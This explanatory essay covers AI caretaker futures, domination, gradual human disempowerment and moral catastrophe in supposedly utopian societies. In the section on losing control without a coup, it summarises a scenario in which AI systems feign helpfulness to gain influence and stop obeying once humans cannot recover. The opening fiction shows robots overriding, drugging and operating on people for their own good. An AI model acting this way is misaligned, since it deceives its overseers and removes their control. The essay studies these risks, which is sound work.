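In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots called humanoids come to a small town with one directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Guarding takes priority over obeying. The humanoids cook, clean and drive, and they stop people from doing anything that might hurt them, which rules out many ordinary activities. A girl who hoped to be a violinist gives up because she will never play as well as they do. The humanoids consider unhappiness an injury and treat it with a drug, then with brain surgery if necessary. Their inventor, Sledge, tries and fails to destroy the central machine that controls them. The humanoids operate on him, and afterwards he is cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. The main character, Underhill, sees this and hurriedly assures the humanoids that he is happy too.

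A survey of the town would show near-perfect contentment, because anyone who complained would risk an operation. Few people would defend this world. It is close to an ordinary dystopia, since Underhill knows exactly what is wrong with it.

The Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain M. Banks, is much more attractive. Its people neither have nor need money. They choose their own looks, can release mood-changing drugs from glands in their brains, and live in perfect health for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the main ships and settlements. The Minds forbid almost nothing, and citizens vote on some questions, including whether to fight a major war.

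In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the Culture's main problem is the presence of the Minds rather than their meddling, although they do use people as pawns. He asks readers whether they would prefer a world with the same health, wealth, freedom and opportunity but no Minds. He compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help to defeat the White Witch, but the lion Aslan does the real work and has no obvious need of them. The Culture justifies its easy life by helping less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do that better and faster by themselves.

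Yudkowsky would rather people now alive grew more intelligent at their own pace, perhaps until they become Minds, and then decided what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. He therefore thinks the first superintelligence should be unconscious, if possible. A conscious one might already have taken over humanity's leading role, and he does not think he has the right to give that role away on behalf of six billion others.

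One reader of the essay replied that if people can grow into Minds, somebody will want to do it at once, and everyone else will be living beside a Mind again. Preventing this would mean holding back the quickest people because the others weren't ready. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had misjudged who needs whom, because some people will always try to seize power by force and a human society needs something like the Minds to protect it from them.

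An unconscious superintelligence would also probably not leave people any more in charge than a conscious one would. If it ran everything, humans would still be the main characters, but they would have no more power than the Culture's citizens do.

### Three possible losses

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017), and in three of them an AI has charge of humans. A *benevolent dictator* runs society for people's good and enforces strict rules, which most people accept. A *protector god* intervenes only to prevent disasters or nudge events, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. A *zookeeper* keeps some humans alive much as people keep animals.

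People in these futures can lack personal autonomy (control over their own lives) or self-government (a share in the decisions that shape their society). They can also lack security against the keeper, so nothing would protect them if the keeper began to treat them badly.

| Future | Do people run their own lives? | Do they govern their society? | What protects them from the keeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
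| Williamson's humanoids | Hardly at all | No | A directive that nobody can amend |
| Banks's Culture | Yes, very freely | On some questions, if the Minds cooperate | The Minds' good character |
| Benevolent dictator | Within strict rules | No | The AI's goals |
| Protector god | Yes | They think so | The AI's goals |
| Zookeeper | Very little | No | The AI's interest in keeping them |

Real societies can also suffer one of these losses without the other. People in Hong Kong under British rule had wide personal freedom, but London appointed their governor. When Britain and China agreed in 1984 to transfer the territory, its residents had no vote and no power over what the next government would do with their freedoms.

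The protector god is the most puzzling case, because its people have autonomy and appear to govern themselves. They may really govern themselves if the god only stops asteroids and plagues. But if it also changes the results of elections it considers dangerous, they are wrong about who is in charge, and they resemble someone in Nozick's experience machine who only seems to be achieving things.

### Why a kind master is still a master

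A person can be at someone's mercy without ever coming to harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls being at someone's mercy "domination", and made it the centre of *Republicanism* (1997), his book about an old tradition of political thought. In his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, without having to answer to them.

Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master who never gives an order. Pettit considers this slave unfree, because the slave does everything with the master's permission and has good reason to watch the master's moods and flatter him. The slave would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. Conversely, a law against dumping waste in a river interferes with people, but it does not dominate them if they control the government that made it.

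By this standard, the Culture's citizens have a master, because the Minds could turn the settlements into prisons and no human could prevent it. On Pettit's view, the citizens have already lost something, even if the Minds stay kind for another eleven thousand years.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference, answer that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave is unfree because masters so often interfere. If the chance of the Minds ever turning on people were one in a trillion, the citizens would have lost almost no freedom. This reply is strong when somebody can estimate the chance, but people living under a superintelligence would have trouble doing so, because most of their evidence about its intentions would come from the superintelligence itself.

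The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a different problem in 2017. Any large enough group of citizens could overpower the rest if its members decided to. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated and the idea is useless. Pettit's defenders can reply that a mob has to organise itself, and that police, courts and other citizens stand in its way. A single AI system that ran the police and the courts would face none of these obstacles, so it would be a clearer example of domination than most human ones.

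People are secure under a keeper only if it cannot turn on them and they can refuse what it does, and change or replace it. The 90% rule in Yudkowsky's story was a crude control of this kind. A keeper that could never change its mind wouldn't be enough. Sledge is desperate because the humanoids are perfectly constant, so he can't correct a directive that he worded badly.

### How people could lose control without a coup

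The humanoids arrive in Underhill's town with all their power already. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a real loss of control to be less obvious. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure over short periods and goals that are not. It is easy to check whether an advertisement persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but hard to check whether someone helped Bob work out if he should. Machine learning finds what works by trying huge numbers of strategies, so it helps far more with the measurable kind of goal. Christiano describes roughly the following course of events:

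1. Companies, police forces and legislatures adopt AI because it improves the results they measure, such as profits, reported crime and voters' approval.
2. For a time these results improve along with the things people really want. When the two diverge, people notice and choose better measures.
3. The whole system becomes too complicated for people to repair by their own reasoning. They hand the repairs to AI as well, and judge those by measurable results too.
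4. Investors still own companies and officials still hold office, but the advisers around them have become very good at making them feel effective. Reformers face resistance from millions of systems that each pursue a simple target.

People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. They would really be getting richer for a while, and Christiano includes the appearance of prosperity among the easily measured goals. This makes a failed utopia especially hard to detect with statistics, because the machines would have learned to improve those too.

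He also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would behave helpfully as long as doing so gained them more influence. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they would have less reason to keep helping. A general might give an order and find that nothing obeyed it. In this scenario, people lose their security because AI systems had gained power over them without their knowing.

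Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain the loss of control differently in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well mainly because these institutions could not function without people, and partly because people vote, boycott and strike. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does that work, companies will no longer have this reason to make what people want.

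Governments similarly depend on taxpayers, soldiers, officials and police. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies with states funded by oil, which have less reason to respond to their people. Citizens of the AI-funded state might keep the vote and enjoy less crime, less corruption and better services. But a government that no longer needed them would lose little by cutting back their liberties, and automated police could stop a protest before it formed.

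Culture could change in the same direction. Ideas and customs now need people to carry them, which limits how much they can harm those people. If AI systems write most of the stories, give most of the advice and increasingly learn from each other, ideas could spread because they suit machines. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version in which human art flourishes as never before but has little influence on the wider culture, as has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America.

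Disempowerment can be *absolute*, where people struggle to get food or land, or *relative*, where people stay rich but their share of influence shrinks. Only the relative kind would be a failed utopia. Suppose human spending starts at 70% of an economy and grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, people would spend more than four times as much as they did at the start, but their spending would make up only 2.6% of the economy. AI systems would direct nearly all the rest, perhaps towards projects that no human understood.

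Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another would move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people who lived on those payments could no longer threaten to withhold taxes or labour, and the state could threaten to stop paying them. Competition also discourages caution at every stage, because a firm or country that keeps humans in charge risks falling behind one that doesn't.

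### Objections to the gradual account

Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in 2019 by pointing out that economists' models of people hiring better-informed agents, such as lawyers and managers, do not generally show clients losing more as the agents get cleverer. The comparison is reassuring as long as courts, rivals and reputations keep agents in line, as they do today. In Christiano's account, AI systems would eventually do the work of courts and rivals too.

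The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the police, so Norway's example doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues along with a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption needs defending, because a society whose labour market and politics were breaking down might stop investing in better AI, or restrict it out of fear, which would halt the process partway. Kulveit and colleagues would expect other countries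 to press on, but competition doesn't always prevent restrictions. Governments have restricted human cloning almost everywhere, although cloning offers much smaller rewards than AI does.

Kulveit and colleagues' definition of the problem raises a further difficulty. They count an institution as aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, but they acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes what people want. If an AI-made culture taught people to want exactly what the machines provided, the institutions would count as perfectly aligned. Anyone who calls that outcome a loss must either hold that people's power over their society matters apart from their satisfaction, or discount those wants as adaptive preferences.

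### What people already hand over to an assistant

Evidence about any of this is scarce, because no society has yet handed its government over to machines. But individuals can give up some of their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

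The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Neither losing a skill nor deferring to someone else counts in itself, so a person who relies on satellite navigation isn't disempowered just because they can't steer by the stars. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

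Sharma and colleagues took 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped and summarised the results so that nobody had to read private conversations. When people graded a test set by hand, over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of theirs. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

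| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI to judge right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

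The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the one for severe potential alone. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and later wrote that the message "wasn't me".

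To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. This is partly a result of the method, because the model treated expressions of regret as one sign of these cases. Users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversations highly.

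Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that Claude did not pressure these users. They asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and usually accepted the answer. This fits the gradual account, in which people give up control because they like what they get in return. High ratings are also poor evidence that someone's judgement is intact, which is a reason to be wary of judging a machine-run society by its citizens' satisfaction.

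The findings also support a less worrying interpretation. Severe cases were rare, and a person who asks for help with a difficult message may simply want help. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. The proportion of potentially disempowering conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among users who chose to leave feedback, and the researchers could not tell whether the assistant, the users or their habits had changed. The conversations also do not measure self-government, since a nation could give up its parliament while its citizens still wrote their own personal messages.

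### The case for being cared for

Most people who have ever lived had no say in how they were governed. They farmed, raised children and worshipped under kings and landlords, and few historians would conclude that their lives were barely worth living. Even in a democracy of 50 million voters, one person's vote almost never changes a result. Someone who moved from such a country to the Culture would give up a tiny share of power and gain centuries of health.

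This argument is convincing about each person's influence, but it leaves out what people can do together. A voter whose ballot never decides anything still benefits from living where voters can dismiss a bad government. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because governments facing elections and press criticism have strong reasons to prevent one. If self-government is valuable mainly because it prevents such disasters, a reliable keeper could prevent them too.

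Many people also choose comfort over political power. Millions have moved to the Gulf monarchies for better pay, although they have no vote there and little prospect of citizenship. The move makes sense, since the money may educate their children or buy their parents a house. But most of them can go home if things turn bad, while people in the care of a superintelligence might have nowhere else to go.

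People in control of their own governments have also started world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities. If a keeper could end such dangers, refusing it to preserve self-government would leave everyone at risk, including children and others who had no say in the decision. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the risk of a keeper turning bad against the risk of people ruining things themselves.

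Suppose that life under a keeper is worth 100 a year and life under human government is worth 60, and that either arrangement can end in a permanent disaster. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000 under both, each lasts 1,000 years on average, so the keeper's world is worth 100,000 in total and the human-governed world 60,000. If human government runs only half the risk, it lasts 2,000 years on average and is worth 120,000, more than the keeper's world, even though each year is worse. So people who value good care over control need to believe both that the keeper's care is better and that the keeper is at least nearly as safe as human government. No one can yet estimate either risk with any confidence.

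John Stuart Mill would have objected to an AI caretaker, even a perfectly safe one. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined an absolute ruler of superhuman ability who managed a nation's affairs for its own good. He expected the people to become mentally and morally passive, because they would have no reason to think about matters they could not affect. This psychological claim could be wrong about people who ran their own towns, schools and clubs while a machine prevented wars. Many citizens of modern democracies already take more interest in these local matters than in national politics.

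Such an arrangement might keep most of what both sides want. An AI could prevent murder, war and epidemics, acting openly and within limits that people had agreed on, and leave every other decision to them. They would have personal autonomy and much self-government. For that freedom to be secure, they would also need to keep the power to change the limits or replace the AI. Whether they could still do so after generations of dependence is a question about lock-in.

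Such an arrangement also leaves people free to do wrong. Elected legislatures upheld slavery for generations, when a keeper with the right values could have ended it in a day. But a keeper with the wrong values could have made slavery permanent, and the slave-owners who voted for those legislatures would probably have thought those values were right.

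## Moral mistakes that the people living there would not notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that in societies that practised slavery or kept women subordinate, the wrong was often not obvious at the time, even to its victims. In a future where everyone seems content, a serious wrong might have no victim who objects, and the people responsible might never learn of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill look for such wrongs in an imagined future they call common-sense utopia.

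In this imagined future, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are very happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. According to a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing liberalism, this future is at least mostly great, because people are rich and free to live as they want, and it doesn't much matter what they choose.

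Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that wealth and freedom give people what they want for themselves. Fixing a moral mistake can require something that few of them want, such as better treatment for beings they regard as tools, so getting richer would not fix it.

### Why a decent society may be doing something terrible

Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably guilty of a great wrong it doesn't recognise. He calls wrongdoing catastrophic if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), affects people on a vast scale, and implicates much of society. He uses a million victims a year as a rough guide to scale.

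Williams argues partly from history. Nearly every past society tortured prisoners, exploited foreigners or oppressed people because of their sex, race or birth, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when many Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the one generation that got everything right. He expects the parents of that generation to have got nearly everything right, and his own parents did not.

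This last point means the historical argument applies less strongly to a long-established utopia than to us, because people born a thousand years into common-sense utopia might well have parents who got nearly everything right. The argument applies more strongly to the founders, and their descendants could inherit their mistakes without noticing.

Williams's other argument relies on the number of ways a society can go wrong, rather than on history. A society can be wrong about who matters morally, what is good for them, how to share wealth, how to punish, whom to help and what it owes to later generations. Suppose someone considers 15 practices and is 95% sure, for each one, that it is not catastrophic. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, which leaves about a 54% chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe.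 Williams argues that even if all of a reader's favourite causes won, the resulting society would probably still be doing something terrible.

The opposite of many of these mistakes could be just as bad. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has for decades tolerated about a million murders a year. If sentience matters instead, killing a hundred million pigs a year may be a catastrophe, even if a pig is only a hundredth as conscious as a person. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, many of the million or so women a year who continue an accidental pregnancy give up careers and plans because their culture has falsely taught them that they should.

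### Objections to Williams

Critics of the historical argument can question whether past wrongdoers were really unaware that they were doing wrong. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, to whom Benson replies in *Culture and Responsibility*, argues that apparent cultural ignorance may show only that people chose not to know. First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* reports a similar observation by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah that the case against slavery had been around for centuries. However, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, points out that if slave traders such as Edward Colston knew slavery was wrong, it is hard to explain how they could do something so awful. If Moody-Adams and Appiah are right, the people of common-sense utopia have probably heard the objections to whatever they are doing wrong and found them easy to ignore. An outsider could then find the mistake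 more easily, but it would be no less likely to occur.

It is also possible that values simply change. Anyone who judges the past by present values will find it full of errors, just as a medieval bishop would find the present full of errors. If values only change, history supports the prediction that later people will condemn us, but not the conclusion that they will be right. Williams assumes that there are moral truths a whole society can miss. People who reject this assumption can still worry about mistakes. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Better Futures* that they can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection.

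*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) argues that the weaker premise of the historical argument is that the present resembles the past, but still calls it arrogant to assume that we have reached a final understanding of morality. People who are unsure whether to eat meat or give more to charity can hardly claim to have such an understanding.

The calculation about 15 practices depends heavily on its assumptions. Someone who was 99% sure that each practice was right would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at only 14%. Moral errors may also occur together. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* reports Beckstead's view that past errors were widespread and correlated. If all 15 practices were right or wrong together, the chance of any catastrophe would be just 5%, but a society that had one would have all 15.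 Williams expects his figure to be too low, partly because some errors exclude each other. For example, a society can't punish the same crimes both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would be 75%. The argument is a good reason to doubt that any society has got everything right, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how likely a society is to have gone badly wrong.

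Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the term "moral catastrophe" from Williams but use it to mean a large loss of value, whether or not anyone has acted wrongly. Some of the mistakes they discuss would wrong someone, while others would only prevent good things from existing.

### Digital beings

Non-biological beings suffer little in common-sense utopia, but the description doesn't specify whether anyone owns them. People there might keep conscious programs as servants, advisers and researchers, and the law might treat these programs like any other software, allowing an owner to copy, alter or delete them.

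The programs might feel no pain and still live much worse lives than they could have. Deleting one might amount to killing it, and if so, killing would happen on an enormous scale. Some people also think it is wrong to own any being that matters morally, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. A designer could make it want to do that work, which would be an extreme case of adaptive preferences. People who believe that no program can feel anything would disagree with all of this and see laws protecting programs as a pointless restriction on their owners.

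Digital beings could also have too many rights. Suppose common-sense utopia has a billion digital citizens who can vote, and they double in number every year by copying themselves. Within seven years they would outnumber the hundred billion humans and could then choose every government. People who think human values have a special importance might regard this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile, even though it happened legally and peacefully. Others, who think minds count equally whatever they are made of, would call it majority rule and say the real mistake would have been to deny digital beings the vote.

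Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why a society might choose badly here. Owners would find it convenient to believe that their programs have no moral claims, and biased training could lead their AI advisers to agree. Others might recognize those claims and not care. A minority who did care might be unable to change the law.

### The size of the population

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, the best population is the one with the most total wellbeing. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some positive level in each life, and subtract any shortfall. Variable-value views combine the total with the average.

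Common-sense utopia might use its resources to support a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each. The same resources might support ten trillion people with a wellbeing of 2, whose lives would be only modestly good. The total view favours the larger population, because its wellbeing adds up to 20 trillion and the smaller one's to 10 trillion. A critical-level view that subtracts 5 from each person's wellbeing gives the smaller population 9.5 trillion and the larger one minus 30 trillion. So common-sense utopia is far too small on the total view, but expanding it in this way would be a disaster on the critical-level view.

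Intuition does not settle the matter, as Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with the hundred billion people at 100. Add 9.9 trillion others at 1, whose lives are just worth living, without affecting anybody else. This doesn't seem to make the world worse.
2. Now change the distribution so that all ten trillion people have 2. This raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality, so it seems to be an improvement.
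3. The world of ten trillion people at 2 must therefore be better than the one we started with. Most people find this very hard to believe.

People who hold the total view accept the conclusion. Those who hold a critical-level view reject the first step, but only by holding that adding people who are glad to be alive makes the world worse. Forethought mentions a more general obstacle, the "impossibility theorems" showing that no theory of population can satisfy all of several conditions that each seem obvious.

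The same dispute arises over how long lives should be. Someone might run a digital being for one blissful hour and then shut it down. On the total view, that hour is a gain. But on a critical-level view that looks at whole lives, a life that short falls below the critical level no matter how blissful it is, and a future full of such beings could therefore be worse than an empty one.

It is hard to name anyone who would be wronged if a society's population were too small or too large. If it were too small, the people who miss out would never exist, and if it were too large, each person would have a life worth living and would probably not have existed otherwise. People in common-sense utopia would have little reason to ask whether their society should be bigger, because growth might not benefit them.

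### Who gets the stars

Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity will probably settle other star systems if it survives this century. The first settlers may take nearly all the resources that humanity will ever reach, because whoever arrives first may be able to hold a star system against later arrivals. A bad rule for sharing those resources could therefore have permanent effects.

If stars are claimed first come, first served, a few people who are unusually willing and able to launch spacecraft could end up owning almost everything, and their values would shape most of the future. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people may claim unowned land by working on it if they leave enough, and as good, for others. The first person to settle a distant star easily meets that condition, but people who take the last unclaimed stars do not.

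Dividing the galaxies equally among everyone alive today could be a mistake, even though it looks fair. About 20 billion galaxies are reachable in principle, so each of the roughly eight billion people would get two and a half. Many would have no use for a galaxy, some would waste theirs, and a few might fill theirs with misery. If the rules limited trade, people with better plans could not buy these shares. Anyone born a year after the division would own nothing unless somebody gave them a share.

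Some environmentalists would object to settlement under any rule and prefer to leave most of the universe as a permanent nature reserve. People whose main concern is suffering might agree, because new worlds could contain new victims. But someone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than the bare rock it replaces would see the reserve as an immense waste.

People in common-sense utopia could make any of these choices without feeling poorer, since they already have what they want. The most likely victims are those who lose out when the universe is divided up and those born after others already own it.

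### How much suffering to allow for the sake of freedom

The people of common-sense utopia are free from unnecessary suffering, but somebody has to decide which suffering is necessary. A person can have a long and very happy life that includes some terrible days, and can refuse treatment that would have prevented those days. A religious community might reject painkillers because it believes pain teaches patience. Its adults can leave whenever they like. Their children did not choose this life, but they might still grow up grateful for it.

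A liberal might protect the children and leave the adults alone. The parents could object that this destroys their way of life. Someone who thinks severe suffering outweighs almost everything else would want to treat the adults too. Without limits, that policy can lead to something like the rule of Williamson's humanoids, who drug the unhappy and operate on those who resist.

How good a society is depends heavily on how much weight one gives to suffering. Suppose that everybody spends one day in a hundred suffering as intensely as they enjoy the other 99. If a day of suffering weighs the same as a day of enjoyment, it cancels one good day. If it weighs ten times as much, it cancels ten, and if it weighs a hundred times as much, the society is worse than nothing. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight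 of comparable goods. At ten times the weight, this society would still keep about nine tenths of its value.

A society can also go wrong by restricting freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a broadly liberal future that bans the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural or might threaten public order, just as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. People who had never had these experiences wouldn't know what they were missing.

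### When no option is safe

People can sometimes guard against a moral mistake without giving up much. Williams gives the example of someone who becomes vegan because they are unsure whether animals matter. But this doesn't work when the opposite choice might also be a catastrophe. A country afraid of fighting unjust wars may abandon people to tyrants. Resources used to avoid one possible mistake also can't be used to avoid another, and nobody can take precautions against a mistake that nobody has thought of. Doing as little as possible isn't safe either, because a society may have a duty to help.

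Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly conclude that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. Compromises are possible on all four questions, but each would leave somebody with a serious objection.

| Question | A possible compromise | Who would still object |
|---|---|---|
| Digital beings | Protect them from harm but give them no vote | People who think that unequal status is unjust in itself |
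| Population | Let it grow only while every life stays very good | Supporters of the total view, if many more modestly good lives were possible |
| Space | Settle half and leave half untouched | People who think that any large settlement risks too much suffering |
| Suffering and freedom | Let adults choose suffering for themselves only | Parents whose way of life depends on raising children in it |

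Some of these objections are stronger than others. If value rises in proportion to the resources people use well, leaving half of space untouched would lose half the value. That is a large loss, but far smaller than the loss from a complete ban on settlement. A compromise may therefore be safe enough on many views even if it is ideal on none. It is less likely to help when people disagree about whether the same thing is good or bad, as they do about ten trillion modestly good lives.

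Philosophical Disquisitions applies the problem to Williams's own remedies of seeking moral knowledge faster and making society easier to reform. If almost any policy might be a catastrophe, these might be too, since moral revolutionaries have led whole societies into disaster. The post proposes reducing suffering as a firmer guide, because we can be more confident about what causes suffering than about what causes joy. That is sensible advice for most present-day decisions, but it is less safe as a rule for the whole future, because a society that cared only about reducing suffering could do so by having no people in it.

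### Whether a flaw that nobody minds is a failure

Easygoing liberals can reply that a society has not failed just because it is wrong according to some moral theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill list views on which the present world is a catastrophe. Many religious believers think that most people follow the wrong faith, opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists object to capitalism and extreme inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill take these views as a sign that one flaw can easily spoil a world. But many of the views contradict each other, so they can't all be right, and the correct view might be an easygoing one that is not on the list. The list is therefore better evidence that some people will object to any society than that every society is going badly wrong.

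The liberal reply works less well when the flaw has victims. If the digital servants of common-sense utopia would rather be free, then not everyone there is content, and the surveys have left the servants out. The humans already believe that people shouldn't harm others, but they are mistaken about who can be harmed. Their society fails by their own standard, so easygoing liberals should condemn it too.

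Digital servants who love their work are a harder case, because they have what they want. On Pettit's account, they are still at their owners' mercy, like a slave with a kind master. A liberal who cares only about whether beings can live as they wish may see nothing wrong, unless it matters how they came to have those wishes.

A population that is too small is the clearest case of a flaw without a victim. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating more happy people. If he is right, common-sense utopia loses nothing by staying at a hundred billion people. Those who think additional happy lives make the world better can still call it a failed utopia because it has fewer such lives than it could, even though they can't identify anyone it has let down.

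One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, suggests that the best future is roughly one where all sentient beings get to do what they want. This standard would protect digital beings who want to be free, but it doesn't settle how many beings a society should create or what it should make them want. The reader concedes that the standard gives no straightforward answers to questions beyond what people want now.

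It also matters whether people would mind the flaw if they understood it. Suppose the humans of common-sense utopia learned how their digital servants really felt, thought about it for years and were horrified. Their present contentment would then rest on ignorance, and their society would fail by their own informed standards, not only by those of an outside theory. If they learned everything relevant and remained content, a moral realist could still say they were wrong, but would have to explain why anyone else was in a better position to judge. After the same long reflection, some might conclude that their society should have been a thousand times larger and others that it was already the right size, so they would disagree about whether they were living in a failed utopia.

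## How narrow the range of near-best futures is

Someone who thinks common-sense utopia should have been a thousand times larger may conclude that it has only a thousandth of the value it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that losses this large would be normal. They claim that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures has even half the value of the best feasible future, an idea they call "no easy eutopia".

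The claim is about futures in which humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to work out what is best and bring it about. Someone who accepts the claim can still expect a mostly-great future if they think later generations will aim for one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if, on that view, the probability of a mostly-great future under these conditions is below about 1%. The more likely such futures are on a view, the more easygoing it is.

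### Measuring a future by a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill value futures by comparing them with gambles between extinction, which has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, which has a value of 1. If common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction, its value is 0.9 and it counts as a eutopia.

The method comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. A ranking of gambles can be represented by numbers like these if it meets four conditions:

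- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it remains better after both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

On this scale, anyone who says that common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best feasible future must also say that a coin toss between that best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is counterintuitive. On some of the moral views they discuss, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than guaranteed common-sense utopia.

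They add that a better gamble is not necessarily one anybody should take. A person might hope for the coin toss to happen and still think it very wrong to risk other people's lives on it. This reply helps with the worry that the theory would license reckless governments, but less with the intuition itself, because most people wouldn't hope for the coin toss either.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest why the intuition might be wrong. People often think one more thing would make their lives nearly ideal, then raise their standards once they have it. Similarly, common-sense utopia may seem close to the best because it solves the problems we know about, but its inhabitants might see far more room for improvement. That is possible, but wanting more after getting used to a good life doesn't show that the life was worth little.

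### Multiplying five factors

Their simplest argument is a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One low score can ruin a future that does well otherwise. In an example from Forethought, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02.

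With five factors, the mean value of a future is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. Moorhouse and MacAskill take the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this model, and its value is about 0.48. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, only about 7% of the best feasible value.

The model also implies how many futures are mostly-great, meaning that they have at least half of the best feasible value. The probability that the product of five such factors exceeds a number t is

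1 − t(1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + s⁴/24), where s = −ln t.

Half of the 99.9th percentile is 0.239, which makes s about 1.43 and the sum in brackets about 4.12. The probability is therefore about 1.6%. The essay formally defines the best feasible future using the 99.99th percentile instead, which raises the best feasible value to 0.64 and lowers the share of mostly-great futures to 0.6%. The choice of percentile therefore determines which side of the 1% line for fussiness the model falls on.

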